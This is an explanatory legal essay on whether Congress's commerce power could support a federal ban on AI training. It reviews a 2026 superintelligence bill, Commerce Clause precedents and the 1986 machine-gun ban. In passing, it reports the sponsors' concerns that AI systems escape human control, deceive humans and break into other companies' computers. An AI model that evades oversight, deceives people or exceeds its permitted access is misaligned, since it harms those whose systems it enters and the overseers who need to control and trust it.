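# Federal bans on domestic manufacture as precedents for prohibiting AI training

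## What a federal ban on AI training would prohibit, and the power it needs

A federal ban on AI training would be an Act of Congress that forbids people and companies in the United States to produce certain artificial intelligence models. Congress has restricted production before: it closed the civilian market to new machine guns, outlawed making heroin and LSD, and for years kept plutonium and enriched uranium in government hands. Those laws apply to making a thing, often on private premises and before any sale, and each must rest on a power that the Constitution grants to Congress. In September 2026, two members of Congress introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which made it a practical question whether the same powers could support a ban on training.

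### What a training run is

A current AI model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. A training run is the computation that finds values for those parameters, which start out more or less random. The training program feeds the function a batch of text, compares its predictions of each next word fragment with the actual one, and calculates what small change to each parameter would have reduced the error. It makes those changes and moves to the next batch. After trillions of fragments, the function can produce fluent prose or working code. Developers usually then run shorter rounds of training to favour answers that follow instructions or solve set problems.

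A large training run requires specialised chips, electricity, data and skilled engineers' time. Its size is usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it performs. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a Meta model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, using up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice perhaps 40% of that, so 10,000 of them would need roughly a month to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in the bill.

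Training produces a file of parameters, called the weights. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Meta's model take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Anyone who has the file can copy it, send it to another state and run it there on far less hardware than training required. Training can take place in one building in one state, and the developer need not sell anything. But the chips and much else used in training came from outside that state, and the weights can leave it within hours.

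### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Representative Greg Casar (D-TX) introduced the bill on September 23, 2026. Its permanent part would forbid any person or entity to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, roughly a system that outperforms people in most domains or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also forbid acquiring and distributing such systems, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

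In these accounts, the bill does not single out training by name but covers it with the word "develop," which raises the constitutional difficulty. A company that distributes a model to customers across the country is plainly engaged in interstate commerce, but this is harder to establish for a company that trains a model and keeps it for its own use.

The bill's temporary part would affect existing developers sooner. Drawing on the bill and its section-by-section summary, Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained on 10^25 or more operations. The industry has already built systems above this threshold, including Meta's 2024 model. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules, neither of which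 has a date. If Congress passed the bill but did not fund the department, the pause could last for years.

The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes an outright ban on systems with these traits, while Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign. The difference is large for developers because much current research aims at systems that improve AI software.

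Once the rules exist, companies would submit plans to the department before development and obtain its approval before public release, Roll Call reports. They would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. The sponsors' one-page summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists duties for the department ranging from monitoring frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" to supervising the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who recklessly violate the law, including people with no tie to an AI company, could face up to 20 years in prison, a term the sponsors liken to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit related assets.

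Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The pause does not apply to anything below the compute threshold, but neither the one-page summary nor the sponsors' September 23 release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, lists an exemption for universities, nonprofit laboratories or the government's own research. The omission matters legally because a laboratory with nothing to sell has the strongest argument that its work is not commerce.

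Findings and a jurisdictional element could help the bill in court. Findings are the facts on which Congress relied, as recorded in the statute, such as the size of the national market in AI services. A jurisdictional element requires the government to prove a link to interstate commerce in each case. Only summaries of the bill were available on this point, and neither device appears in them. Summaries that short would probably leave out such clauses, so the bill may contain both.

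The bill had no number when it was introduced, and Tom's Guide reports that it remains in committee. It is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder rules, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). President Trump has resisted calls for more federal oversight of AI. The bill is still a useful test case for constitutional law, because any later ban on training would need the same kind of authority.

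### Why danger is not enough

A state legislature would need no special grant of authority to ban AI training within its borders, because states have the police power, a general power to legislate for health, safety and welfare. Congress lacks this general power. Article I of the Constitution lists the subjects on which it may legislate, the Tenth Amendment reserves the rest to the states or the people, and every federal statute must rest on at least one of the enumerated powers. Ordinary murder is therefore a state crime, and federal murder statutes cover cases with some federal connection, such as the killing of a federal officer or a killing on federal land.

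Showing that superintelligence might kill everyone would not, by itself, give Congress authority to ban it. A government lawyer defending the ban would also have to identify a constitutional power that authorizes it. The sponsors' public case is mostly about danger. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the September 3 announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, mentions systems escaping human control, new viruses made with AI, and companies that have not kept their own safety promises.

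A federal ban on AI training would most likely rest on the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate commerce with foreign nations, among the states and with the Indian tribes. The Necessary and Proper Clause lets Congress pass laws that carry the other federal powers into effect. Lawyers often use the two together. If Congress may regulate a national market, it may also regulate some local conduct when it must do so to make the market regulation work. The powers to tax and to provide for defence support some of the older production bans, and a drafter might try to use those powers too.

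### Lopez and Morrison

From 1937 until 1995 the Supreme Court struck down no federal regulation of private conduct for exceeding the commerce power. The case that ended this period began in March 1992, when Alfonso Lopez brought a concealed handgun to his high school in San Antonio. Texas charged him but dropped the case when federal prosecutors charged him under the Gun-Free School Zones Act of 1990, which made it a crime to knowingly possess a firearm within 1,000 feet of a school. According to the appeals court, Lopez said he was to receive $40 for delivering the gun to someone else. Prosecutors did not need to prove that or any other commercial fact, because the Act required only knowing possession within the zone.

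In *United States v. Lopez* (1995) the Court held, by five votes to four, that Congress had no power to pass the law. Chief Justice William Rehnquist's opinion sorted earlier decisions into three categories. Congress may regulate the channels of interstate commerce, such as highways and shipping routes, and may keep harmful goods out of them. It may protect the instrumentalities of commerce, such as aircraft and railway cars, together with the persons and things that move in it. And it may regulate activities that substantially affect interstate commerce, even where they take place inside one state. Carrying a gun near a school could only belong in this last category, and the Court found four weaknesses in the case for putting it there:

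- Possessing a gun in a school zone is not economic activity, and the ban was not an essential part of a larger regulation of economic activity that local exceptions would undercut.
- The statute had no jurisdictional element to confine it to guns with some tie to interstate commerce.
- Congress had made no findings about the effect of guns in schools on commerce. The Court does not normally demand them, but they might have shown a link that was not visible to the naked eye.
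- The link that the government offered was too long. Its lawyers argued that violent crime raises insurance costs and deters travel, and that frightened pupils learn less and so become less productive workers.

Rehnquist objected that accepting the last argument would require the Court to "pile inference upon inference" until the commerce power became a general police power. By the same reasoning, Congress could regulate family life or the school curriculum, since both affect national productivity. The four dissenters, led by Justice Stephen Breyer on this point, thought that Congress could reasonably have considered school violence a serious economic problem and that the Court should have left that judgment to Congress.

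Congress fixed the statute in 1996 by adding findings and limiting the offence to guns that have moved in, or otherwise affect, interstate or foreign commerce. Federal appeals courts have upheld the new version. The limit rarely prevents a prosecution, since nearly every gun has crossed a state line at some point. The same wording would be harder to use in a ban on production, because a model still in training has not moved anywhere. A drafter would have to tie the offence to something else, perhaps the chips or the developer's business.

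In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Court held that congressional findings are not enough on their own to sustain a law when they rest on the chain of inferences that *Lopez* had rejected. Christy Brzonkala, a student at Virginia Tech, alleged that two football players had raped her. She sued them under the Violence Against Women Act of 1994, which let victims of gender-motivated violence claim damages in federal court. Unlike in *Lopez*, Congress had compiled a large record of the lost work, medical bills and deterred travel that such violence caused. The Court still struck down the provision, again by five to four.

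The decision also addresses aggregation, the practice of judging the combined effect of everyone's similar conduct rather than the effect of one person's. The government had added up the national cost of violence against women. The majority refused to let Congress regulate non-economic violent crime based only on such a total. It did not categorically bar aggregating non-economic conduct, but it observed that the Court had so far upheld regulation of local activity only when that activity was economic.

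Congress seems to have a much stronger case for regulating a commercial training run than for regulating a gun in a school, because a firm spends a great deal of money on the run to make a product for a national market. The ban would be harder to defend if the government relied mainly on the economic damage a catastrophe would do, since that is close to the costs-of-crime argument that failed twice. The sponsors' example of AI systems that broke into other companies' computers has a more direct link to interstate commerce, because those computers are used in interstate business.

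### Deference, and who brings the case

Under the substantial-effects test, judges apply rational-basis review. They decide only whether Congress could reasonably have believed that the regulated activity substantially affects interstate commerce, not whether it does. The Supreme Court restated this standard in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), its decision on home-grown marijuana. A challenger will therefore usually lose even if an economist testifies that one laboratory has no effect on the national market.

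It is not entirely clear how this deference fits with *Lopez* and *Morrison*. In both cases the dissenters applied the deferential test and would have upheld the law, while the majorities closely examined the kind of activity Congress had chosen to regulate. The most workable reading is that judges defer to Congress on the size of an effect but decide for themselves whether the activity is economic and whether the causal chain is too long. On that reading, courts reviewing a training ban would defer heavily on how much AI matters to the economy, but little on whether a university's unsold research model is an economic product.

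A facial challenge attacks a statute as a whole, and under the usual test, from *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the challenger must show that no valid application exists. An as-applied challenge attacks the use of the statute against particular conduct and leaves the rest standing. In *Lopez*, the Court struck down the whole offence, although Lopez's own errand, for which he was to be paid $40, looked rather commercial. Large AI companies would be poorly placed to bring a facial challenge, because their own training runs are among the clearest valid applications of a ban. An as-applied challenge would suit a nonprofit or academic laboratory better. Such challengers would be rarer than in drug or firearms cases because of the compute threshold, since a person working at home cannot perform 10^25 operations. However, the permanent ban on superintelligence has no such threshold in the sponsors'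 summaries.

### The earlier bans

The 1986 machine-gun ban forbids civilians to possess or transfer machine guns, except those lawfully possessed before it took effect. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 makes it a crime to manufacture drugs in Schedule I, its most restricted class, without federal registration. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and rewrote it in 1954. The Act first reserved fissile material to the government and now allows private parties to produce it only under licence.

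All three laws remain in force, but courts have tested them to different degrees. Federal appeals courts have upheld the machine-gun ban on inconsistent grounds, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Commerce Clause supports it. In *Raich*, the Supreme Court upheld the drug law as applied to people who grew or used marijuana for themselves, but the challengers accepted the statute as a whole. The controls on fissile material appear never to have faced a serious Commerce Clause challenge, so their survival is much stronger evidence that people accepted them than that a court would have upheld them.

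## When making something counts as commerce

A training run makes something, and for about fifty years the Supreme Court held that making things was not commerce. A federal ban on AI training would have failed under that rule, however dangerous the product. The Court abandoned the rule between 1937 and 1942, and modern federal bans on production depend on that change. Justice Clarence Thomas and several constitutional scholars want the Court to restore some version of the old rule.

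### Manufacture and commerce

J. S. Kidd ran a distillery in Polk County, Iowa, under a county permit to make alcohol for mechanical, medicinal, culinary and sacramental purposes. He sold all of it out of state. When the state courts ordered the distillery closed, Kidd argued that Iowa was interfering with interstate commerce. In *Kidd v. Pearson* (1888), the Supreme Court sided with Iowa. Justice Lucius Lamar wrote that manufacture is "the fashioning of raw materials into a change of form for use," while commerce is buying and selling and the transportation that goes with them. He reasoned that Kidd's exports made no difference, because otherwise Congress would have power over any producer who had a distant buyer in mind, and jurisdiction would depend on "the secret and changeable intention of the producer."

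The case concerned a state's power, not that of Congress. At the time, judges treated the commerce power as partly exclusive to Congress, so a broad definition of commerce would have taken away the states' control over their own factories. That reason for defining commerce narrowly no longer applies, because modern law usually lets the state and federal governments regulate the same factory.

Seven years later the Court used the definition to limit the Sherman Antitrust Act. The American Sugar Refining Company had bought four Philadelphia refineries, which gave it about 98% of the country's refining capacity, and the federal government sued under the Act to undo the purchases. In *United States v. E. C. Knight Co.* (1895), the Court held that a monopoly of manufacture was not a monopoly of commerce, even though the refiners sold their sugar across state lines.

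Congress then tried to control production by controlling shipment. A 1916 law banned the interstate shipment of goods from factories that employed children under 14. The Court struck it down 5–4 in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918). The Court had earlier let Congress ban the interstate shipment of lottery tickets and impure food, but the majority said that in those cases transport helped cause the harm. Cloth from a mill that employed children was harmless when it was shipped, so the majority concluded that Congress was really regulating the mill.

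*Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) took the rule furthest. Congress had regulated labour relations in coal mines, partly because strikes interrupted the national fuel supply. The Court held that mining was local and that Congress could regulate it only if its effect on commerce was "direct." The size of the effect was irrelevant, so the output of every mine in the country affected commerce only indirectly, just as one man's ton of coal did. The majority wrote that the "matter of degree has no bearing upon the question here," a
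passage the Court quoted and rejected in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942).

### What the Eighteenth Amendment proves

The Eighteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in January 1919, banned "the manufacture, sale, or transportation of intoxicating liquors" for drinking. People often cite it as proof that Congress cannot use an ordinary statute to ban the manufacture of a product. By that reasoning, Congress would also need an amendment to ban the making of AI models.

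This is right about the law of the time. When Congress sent the amendment to the states in December 1917, *Kidd* and *Knight* were still good law, and the courts would very likely have struck down a permanent peacetime statute closing every distillery. The temporary wartime ban relied on the war power. Congress had already used its commerce power in the Webb-Kenyon Act of 1913, which banned shipping liquor into a state in violation of that state's laws.

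But the amendment also banned imports, exports and transportation, and Congress already had clear authority over foreign trade and interstate transport. So the fact that the amendment covered a subject does not prove that Congress lacked power over it. Prohibitionists also wanted the ban to last. A later Congress could repeal a statute by simple majority, but repealing an amendment takes two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states.

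The history of child labour is a better test of the claim. After *Hammer*, Congress proposed an amendment that would have let it regulate child labour, but too few states ratified it. *Child Labor and State Constitutionalism* (Hammond and Hershkoff 2026) describes that defeat and notes that Congress nevertheless banned "oppressive" child labour in the Fair Labor Standards Act, almost ninety years ago. The Court upheld the Act's method of regulation in 1941, so Congress turned out not to need the amendment it had thought necessary. The Eighteenth Amendment is likewise good evidence of what lawyers believed in 1917, but little evidence of what Congress may do under later decisions.

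### How the distinction fell

*NLRB v. Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp.* (1937) began when the country's fourth-largest steelmaker fired ten union workers at its plant in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The company argued that federal labour law could not reach steelmaking because it was manufacture. The Court rejected that argument by five votes to four. Jones & Laughlin brought iron ore to Pennsylvania from its own mines in Michigan and Minnesota and sent most of its steel out of the state, so a strike at the plant would have disrupted traffic in both directions. The Court's test was whether the activity had a close and substantial relation to interstate commerce, which it judged by how the business operated in practice.

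*United States v. Darby* (1941) concerned a Georgia sawmill owner who had paid his workers less than the new federal minimum wage. The Fair Labor Standards Act barred the interstate shipment of goods made by underpaid workers and directly required employers who produced goods for interstate commerce to pay the minimum. The Court upheld both provisions unanimously. It held that Congress could exclude goods from interstate commerce whatever its motive, and could regulate wages at the mill to make that exclusion work. The Court called *Hammer* "novel when made and unsupported by any provision of the Constitution," as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog. A drafter could copy this two-part structure for AI by banning both the interstate distribution of certain weights and the training that produces them.

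*Wickard* extended federal power from goods made for sale across state lines, which *Darby* had covered, to goods that their maker might never sell. The Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1938 was meant to raise wheat prices by limiting supply. The Secretary of Agriculture set a national acreage and divided it among states, counties and farms. In years of heavy surplus, compulsory marketing quotas applied unless more than a third of the farmers who voted opposed them. In 1941, 81% voted in favour.

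Roscoe Filburn kept dairy cattle and poultry on a small farm in Montgomery County, Ohio. He usually sold part of his wheat, fed part to his animals, ground some into flour and saved the rest for seed. The government allotted him 11.1 acres for the 1941 crop, but he sowed 23. The extra 11.9 acres produced 239 bushels, on which he owed a penalty of 49 cents a bushel, or $117.11. He owed it whether or not he sold the wheat, because the Act counted all of the excess as "available for marketing."

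Justice Robert Jackson's opinion connected those bushels to the national price of wheat. Congress may regulate the price of goods in interstate commerce, and the price of wheat depends on supply and demand. Wheat in a farmer's barn affects supply because he can sell it if the price rises, which would check the rise. If he never sells it, it still affects demand because he uses it instead of buying wheat. Home use was also the most variable part of national consumption. It varied by more than 20% of average production, while the amounts eaten as food and used as seed stayed fairly steady.

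With a national crop of roughly 800 million bushels at the time, a variation of that size would be at least 160 million bushels, about 670,000 times Filburn's excess. His own contribution was trivial, but the Supreme Court held that Congress could consider it together with that of everyone in a similar position. The quota programme was supporting a farm price of about $1.16 a bushel when the world price was 40 cents. Farmers would weaken the programme if they could grow as much wheat as they liked for their own use.

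*Wickard* let Congress regulate wheat grown for a farmer's own use without holding that growing it is commerce. Jackson wrote that Congress can reach a local activity that "may not be regarded as commerce" if it has a substantial economic effect on interstate commerce. Government lawyers defending a training ban would therefore have to show that training has such an effect, or that Congress must control it to regulate commerce effectively, but not that training is itself commerce.

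The wheat programme was also much milder than a ban. Filburn could have avoided the penalty by storing the excess, handing it over to the government, or cutting it for hay before threshing, and the programme raised the price of the wheat he sold. The Court discussed these options under the Due Process Clause, after settling the question of federal power. A training ban without such alternatives would be harsher on developers, but this alone would not put it outside the commerce power.

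### Activity and inactivity

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most Americans to have health insurance. Its defenders argued, much as the Court had in *Wickard*, that people who go without insurance collectively shift large medical costs onto everyone else. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), Chief Justice John Roberts and the four dissenters agreed that the commerce power covers existing activity and does not let Congress order people into a market. The Court upheld the requirement only as a tax. Because the dissenters did not join Roberts's opinion, lawyers still dispute whether its commerce analysis binds lower courts.

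Training counts as activity. A developer gathers data, installs chips and runs them for weeks, and a ban would order it to stop without ordering anyone to buy or build anything. Roberts distinguished Filburn from the uninsured because Filburn was at least growing wheat. The duty to submit plans under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would likewise apply only to companies that chose to develop advanced AI. *NFIB* would be a more serious obstacle if Congress ordered companies that had never trained a model to start doing safety research.

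In *Reviving the Commerce Clause, One Home-Distilled Spirit at a Time*, Nachmany observes that *Lopez*, *Morrison* and *NFIB* all rested on a finding that the conduct was not commerce. He concludes that these cases are harder to use against a law that does regulate commerce. A company that trains a model in order to sell access to it would therefore have difficulty using them to challenge a ban on training.

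### The originalist case for restoring the line

Originalists hold that judges should read the Constitution's words as the public understood them at ratification. Thomas argued in *Lopez* that "commerce" then meant buying, selling and bartering, and transport for those purposes, and that farming and manufacturing were separate activities. He repeated the argument in his *Raich* dissent and twice more in June 2026. According to Reason's *On Marijuana and Guns, Clarence Thomas Still Wants To Limit Federal Power* (2026), in *United States v. Hemani*, a case about a federal law against gun possession by drug users, he doubted that the commerce power could support a ban on possession unconnected to any interstate sale. His concurrence in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, a case about weedkiller labels, went further, saying that the federal pesticide statute is probably unconstitutional in many applications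 because it regulates sales within a single state and even how people use a product in their own backyards.

The fullest recent statement of the historical case is *Brief of Professor Randy E. Barnett as Amicus Curiae* (Barnett, 2026), by the Georgetown law professor who argued *Raich* for the marijuana users and lost. The brief cites founding-era dictionaries that define commerce as trade, exchange or intercourse. At the Philadelphia Convention, Charles Pinckney proposed a power to promote "agriculture, commerce, trades and manufactures," a list that would have been redundant if commerce already included the rest. Alexander Hamilton also treated manufacturing and trade as different things when he wrote in *The Federalist* that manufacturing supplies the materials for trade.

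This evidence is fairly strong on the meaning of "commerce" but weaker on how far Congress may reach beyond commerce in order to regulate it, which is the issue in most production cases. Both sides rely on *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), in which Chief Justice John Marshall reserved the "completely internal commerce" of a state to that state. Barnett quotes this phrase in favour of a narrow power. But Marshall described the reserved matters as those that "do not affect other states" and that Congress need not touch to carry out its general powers, and Jackson relied on the same opinion in *Wickard* to support a broad power.

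Barnett accepts that the Necessary and Proper Clause lets Congress regulate some local conduct, but he objects to the rational-basis deference in *Raich* and would require the government to show a real need to reach that conduct. He also relies on *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections* (2026), a spending-power case, which he reads as requiring a law to be incidental to an enumerated power and not merely useful for a statute's goals.

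Critics mostly respond by listing the laws that would be struck down. Truthdig's *Clarence Thomas Is Turning Federal Regulations Into Kindling* quotes the legal commentator Ian Millhiser, who names the federal minimum wage, the right to unionise and the bans on child labour and workplace discrimination. Employers and workers have relied on some of these laws since the 1930s. Thomas acknowledged in *Lopez* that precedent and reliance might prevent a complete return to the original understanding. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who was in the five-justice majority, wrote separately that the Court had a large stake in keeping this area of law stable and that Congress may legislate for a single national market.

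Other critics say the distinction no longer describes the economy. The New Republic's *Clarence Thomas Dreams of Monarchy* calls it somewhat absurd to separate farming and manufacturing from commerce, since farmers and manufacturers produce things for economic reasons. Williams (2023), in *It Looks Like 2 of the 9 Supreme Court Justices Are Willing*, points out that production, purchase and use are now spread widely among the states. An originalist can answer that a changed economy is a reason to amend the Constitution. The reliance argument is harder to answer, because it applies even if Thomas is right about 1788.

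There do not seem to be enough votes for a full restoration. Justice Neil Gorsuch joined a 2023 opinion in which Thomas took a similar view, so Williams counts two justices out of nine. No one joined Thomas's concurrence in *Monsanto*. Gorsuch dissented from the result in that case, so his not joining is only weak evidence that he has changed his mind.

### What a restored distinction would do to a training ban

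Training is manufacture under *Kidd*'s definition, because it turns data, electricity and chip time into a file of weights. If the Court restored the old law completely, Congress could not use the commerce power to ban training directly, even by a company that meant to sell the model in every state. Proof that the model would wreck the national economy would not save the ban, because the size of the effect would be irrelevant under *Carter Coal*.

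Congress would still have considerable power over the business around training. It could ban selling access to a model, or transferring its weights, across state lines, since even *Hammer* left Congress free to keep harmful articles out of interstate commerce. It could restrict imports of advanced chips, most of which come from Taiwan. It could also stop a data centre in one state from renting computing power to a developer in another, since Thomas's own definition of commerce includes services.

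These measures would make prohibited training expensive and hard to profit from. They would not apply to a company that already owned its chips, trained a model in one state and used it only internally, though such a model could be as dangerous as one on sale. States could ban that training, as Iowa banned Kidd's distilling, but the developer could move to a state with no ban.

The Court is more likely to make a narrower change, limiting or overruling *Raich* but leaving *Darby* alone. *McNutt*, the home-distilling case, may not lead to that change, since Barnett reports that the government no longer defends that ban under the commerce power. His preferred test would treat an activity as economic if people do it for gain. Training by OpenAI or Google would easily qualify, so a ban would probably survive as applied to them. A university that trained a model for research and never sold it would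 have a much better case. The government would then have to prove that it could not control the interstate trade in dangerous models without stopping the university too. It could argue that a law that applies only at the first sale may come too late, since weights are easy to send out of state. The university would reply that Congress was using commerce as a pretext for a general safety law, and it could quote the sponsors' speeches about the danger.

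## The 1986 machine-gun ban

*Wickard* let Congress limit how much wheat a farmer grew for his own use. With machine guns, Congress went further and ended production for private owners. Section 922(o) of Title 18, the federal criminal code, doesn't mention production, but it makes it unlawful "for any person to transfer or possess a machinegun," roughly a gun that fires more than one shot at a single pull of the trigger. A knowing violation carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors charged 451 people under the section in 2023, according to the Texas Public Policy Foundation's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began a current lawsuit against the ban.

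### How a ban on possession stops production

Anyone who builds a machine gun possesses it as soon as it works, so the builder commits a crime even without selling the gun or taking it outside. The ban also works through the National Firearms Act of 1934, which taxes machine guns and requires owners to register them. Under that act, a private maker needs advance approval from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). The ATF must refuse if possessing the gun would be illegal, as it has been since 1986 for nearly every new machine gun a private person might want to make. These refusals freeze the number of legal machine guns in private hands at its 1986 level, as the appeals judge Joel Flaum explained in *United States of America v. John W. Kenney* (1996).

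The ban exempts federal, state and local governments and people acting under their authority, so manufacturers can still build machine guns for the army and the police. It also exempts guns that someone lawfully possessed before May 19, 1986, the day the section took effect, and private owners may keep, sell and buy these. The ATF counts about 234,718 registered guns that can still pass between private individuals. This count appears in the *Appendix* that Hawkins and Itoh (2026) filed in the Supreme Court for Jamaion Wilson, a Texas man serving ten years under the section.

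J. D. Farmer wanted to make a machine gun for himself and tried to use the government exemption, arguing that ATF approval would put the gun "under the authority of" the United States. The Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals rejected the argument in *Farmer v. Higgins* (1990). If he had won, the ATF could have kept approving new machine guns for private owners as it had before the ban.

### A floor amendment without findings

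The ban is an exception within the Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986, which mostly loosened federal gun law. Witnesses at Senate hearings in 1979 and 1980 had complained that federal agents were using the Gun Control Act of 1968 against ordinary owners as vigorously as against criminals. Congress responded in the 1986 Act by legalising interstate sales of rifles and shotguns, letting people send ammunition by post, and protecting travellers who carried locked-up guns through states with stricter laws.

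On April 10, 1986, as House debate time was running out, Representative William Hughes proposed the ban as an amendment. His only recorded explanation was, "I do not know why anyone would object to the banning of machineguns." The House adopted it by voice vote, without further debate. The Senate discussed the amendment briefly, focusing mainly on the exemptions, and Senator James McClure complained that the House had inserted the language at the last minute and left no history to show what it meant.

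Congress made no findings about machine guns and interstate commerce. The Act's findings concern the rights of gun owners and the need to spare them unnecessary federal restrictions. The nearest thing to a commercial explanation is in a committee report on an earlier House bill, which described machine guns as weapons that racketeers and drug traffickers used to protect drugs and their profits.

Section 922(o) also has no jurisdictional element. Congress evidently knew how to write one, because a neighbouring provision it amended in the same Act forbids felons to possess guns "in or affecting commerce." When the Supreme Court struck down the school-zone gun ban in *Lopez* (1995), partly because the ban lacked findings and a jurisdictional element, machine-gun defendants could point out that section 922(o) lacked both too.

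### Why the appeals courts upheld it

Every federal appeals court that decided the question in the two years after *Lopez* upheld the ban, but the courts disagreed about which of the three categories of commerce power supported it.

In *United States v. Wilks* (1995), the Tenth Circuit treated machine guns as things in interstate commerce, reasoning that their flow across state lines is itself interstate commerce and does not merely affect it. That is a good reason to let Congress regulate guns that cross state lines, but it does not explain why Congress may punish someone whose gun never left the state.

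A Fifth Circuit panel tried to close this gap in *United States v. Kirk* (1995). It reasoned, by two votes to one, that because owners may keep the machine guns they lawfully had in 1986, anyone with an illegal one must have acquired it afterwards through an illegal transfer. Punishing possession would therefore reduce demand in the interstate market and let the police catch buyers when they missed the sale. The Ninth Circuit found this persuasive in *United States v. Rambo* (1996) and upheld the ban as a regulation of the channels of commerce.

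The argument fails for people who make their own machine guns, because they acquire them without any transfer. John Kenney had a semiautomatic TEC-9 pistol altered to fire automatically, which an FBI agent found in his Wisconsin home. In upholding Kenney's conviction for the Seventh Circuit, Flaum pointed out that an owner can turn a semiautomatic gun into a machine gun with raw materials, and that worn parts may occasionally do the same by accident. He concluded that neither the channels of commerce nor the things moving through them could justify the whole statute.

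Flaum relied instead on the power over activities that substantially affect interstate commerce, particularly the comprehensive-scheme argument. Congress wanted to hold the private stock of machine guns at its 1986 level. People who made their own would defeat that freeze, much as farmers who grew extra wheat for themselves would have weakened the quota programme in *Wickard*. He expressly included possession "resulting from home manufacture." This is the only one of the three theories that easily covers a person who makes a banned thing and keeps it.

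*Lopez* had criticised the school-zone law as a sharp break with earlier federal gun laws, whereas Congress had singled out machine guns since 1934. Flaum also saw the 1986 ban as one more step in that history, and thought Congress deserved some deference because of its long experience with the subject.

Other courts also upheld the ban. The Sixth Circuit did so under all three categories in *United States v. Beuckelaere* (1996), and the Third Circuit relied on substantial effects in *United States v. Rybar* (1996). The Fifth Circuit used Flaum's historical argument in a short unsigned opinion, *United States v. Knutson* (1997), after the full court had failed to reach a majority.

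These decisions give uneven support to a new kind of production ban. The theories based on movement and transfer do little to justify banning production by someone who keeps the product. The historical argument is stronger for subjects that Congress has regulated for decades, and AI training is not one of them. The comprehensive-scheme argument could apply to a new subject, but only if Congress also regulated the market that home production would undermine.

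### Alito and Jones against the ban

Raymond Rybar, a licensed gun dealer, sold two submachine guns to the same customer at a Pennsylvania gun show in 1992. Although the sales were commercial, he pleaded guilty to possessing the guns, so his appeal concerned Congress's power to ban possession. Samuel Alito, a Third Circuit judge who joined the Supreme Court in 2006, dissented. He called section 922(o) "the closest extant relative" of the law struck down in *Lopez*, because both punished possession within a single state without congressional findings or a jurisdictional element.

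Alito thought the government was asking the court to assume the effect on commerce it needed to prove. If possessing machine guns inside one state had a large effect on interstate commerce, Congress or the executive could have gathered evidence of it. He suggested that the ban might survive with such evidence, with findings, or with a requirement that prosecutors prove a link to commerce in each case. The majority replied that *Lopez* did not make Congress "play Show and Tell with the federal courts."

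The majority was right that *Lopez* had not made findings compulsory, but Alito did not claim that it had. He asked what a court should do when Congress has been silent and the link to commerce is not obvious. The majority answered by relying partly on findings from earlier gun laws. Those findings mostly concerned the firearms trade, so they have little bearing on a person who keeps a gun at home.

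The objections received more support in the Fifth Circuit. In *United States of America v. William Joseph Kirk* (1997), all but one of the court's active judges reheard Kirk's case and split eight to eight, which left his conviction in place and set no precedent. Both sides wrote opinions. Judge Edith Jones, writing for the eight who would have reversed, objected to the ban on possession but not the ban on transfers. She reasoned that Congress could target the trade in machine guns directly by banning transfers, so it did not need to punish people who were not trading.

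She also rejected the comparison with wheat. Filburn's wheat replaced purchases in a lawful market whose price Congress was supporting. Congress wanted no lawful private market in new machine guns, so a homemade one could not displace a lawful purchase. She thought drug laws were different too, because Congress had made detailed findings about drugs, and because one batch of drugs is interchangeable with another and hard to trace to its origin, while guns can be identified and traced.

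Her broadest objection was that if Congress may ban possession of a thing to reduce demand for it, Congress may ban possession of anything. She was equally sceptical of Flaum's historical argument, which would let each federal regulation justify the next.

Judge Patrick Higginbotham, writing for four of the eight judges who voted to affirm, answered with evidence that Congress had not gathered. He cited press reports that drug smugglers favoured the MAC-10 submachine gun, and a long list of court cases in which drug dealers had machine guns. He also gave figures for the ATF's machine-gun seizures, which fell 71%, from 2,854 in fiscal year 1986 to 834 in 1987. He concluded that Congress could rationally have expected a freeze on new machine guns to weaken the drug trade.

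The drop is suggestive, but it covers a single year and could partly reflect changes in enforcement. Jones's more basic objection was that Higginbotham, like Breyer in his *Lopez* dissent, was supplying a justification that Congress never gave. Higginbotham accepted that courts should give some weight to the lack of findings and said that it would have decided a closer case. Findings take little effort to write, and their absence lost this statute votes, so a drafter has good reason to include them.

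Higginbotham was more persuasive about jurisdictional elements. He pointed out that a gun satisfies such an element if it has ever crossed a state line, so Congress could use one to ban possession of almost any gun, while his own reasoning applied only to an unusually destructive class of weapons. The critics' proposed remedy might therefore have expanded federal power.

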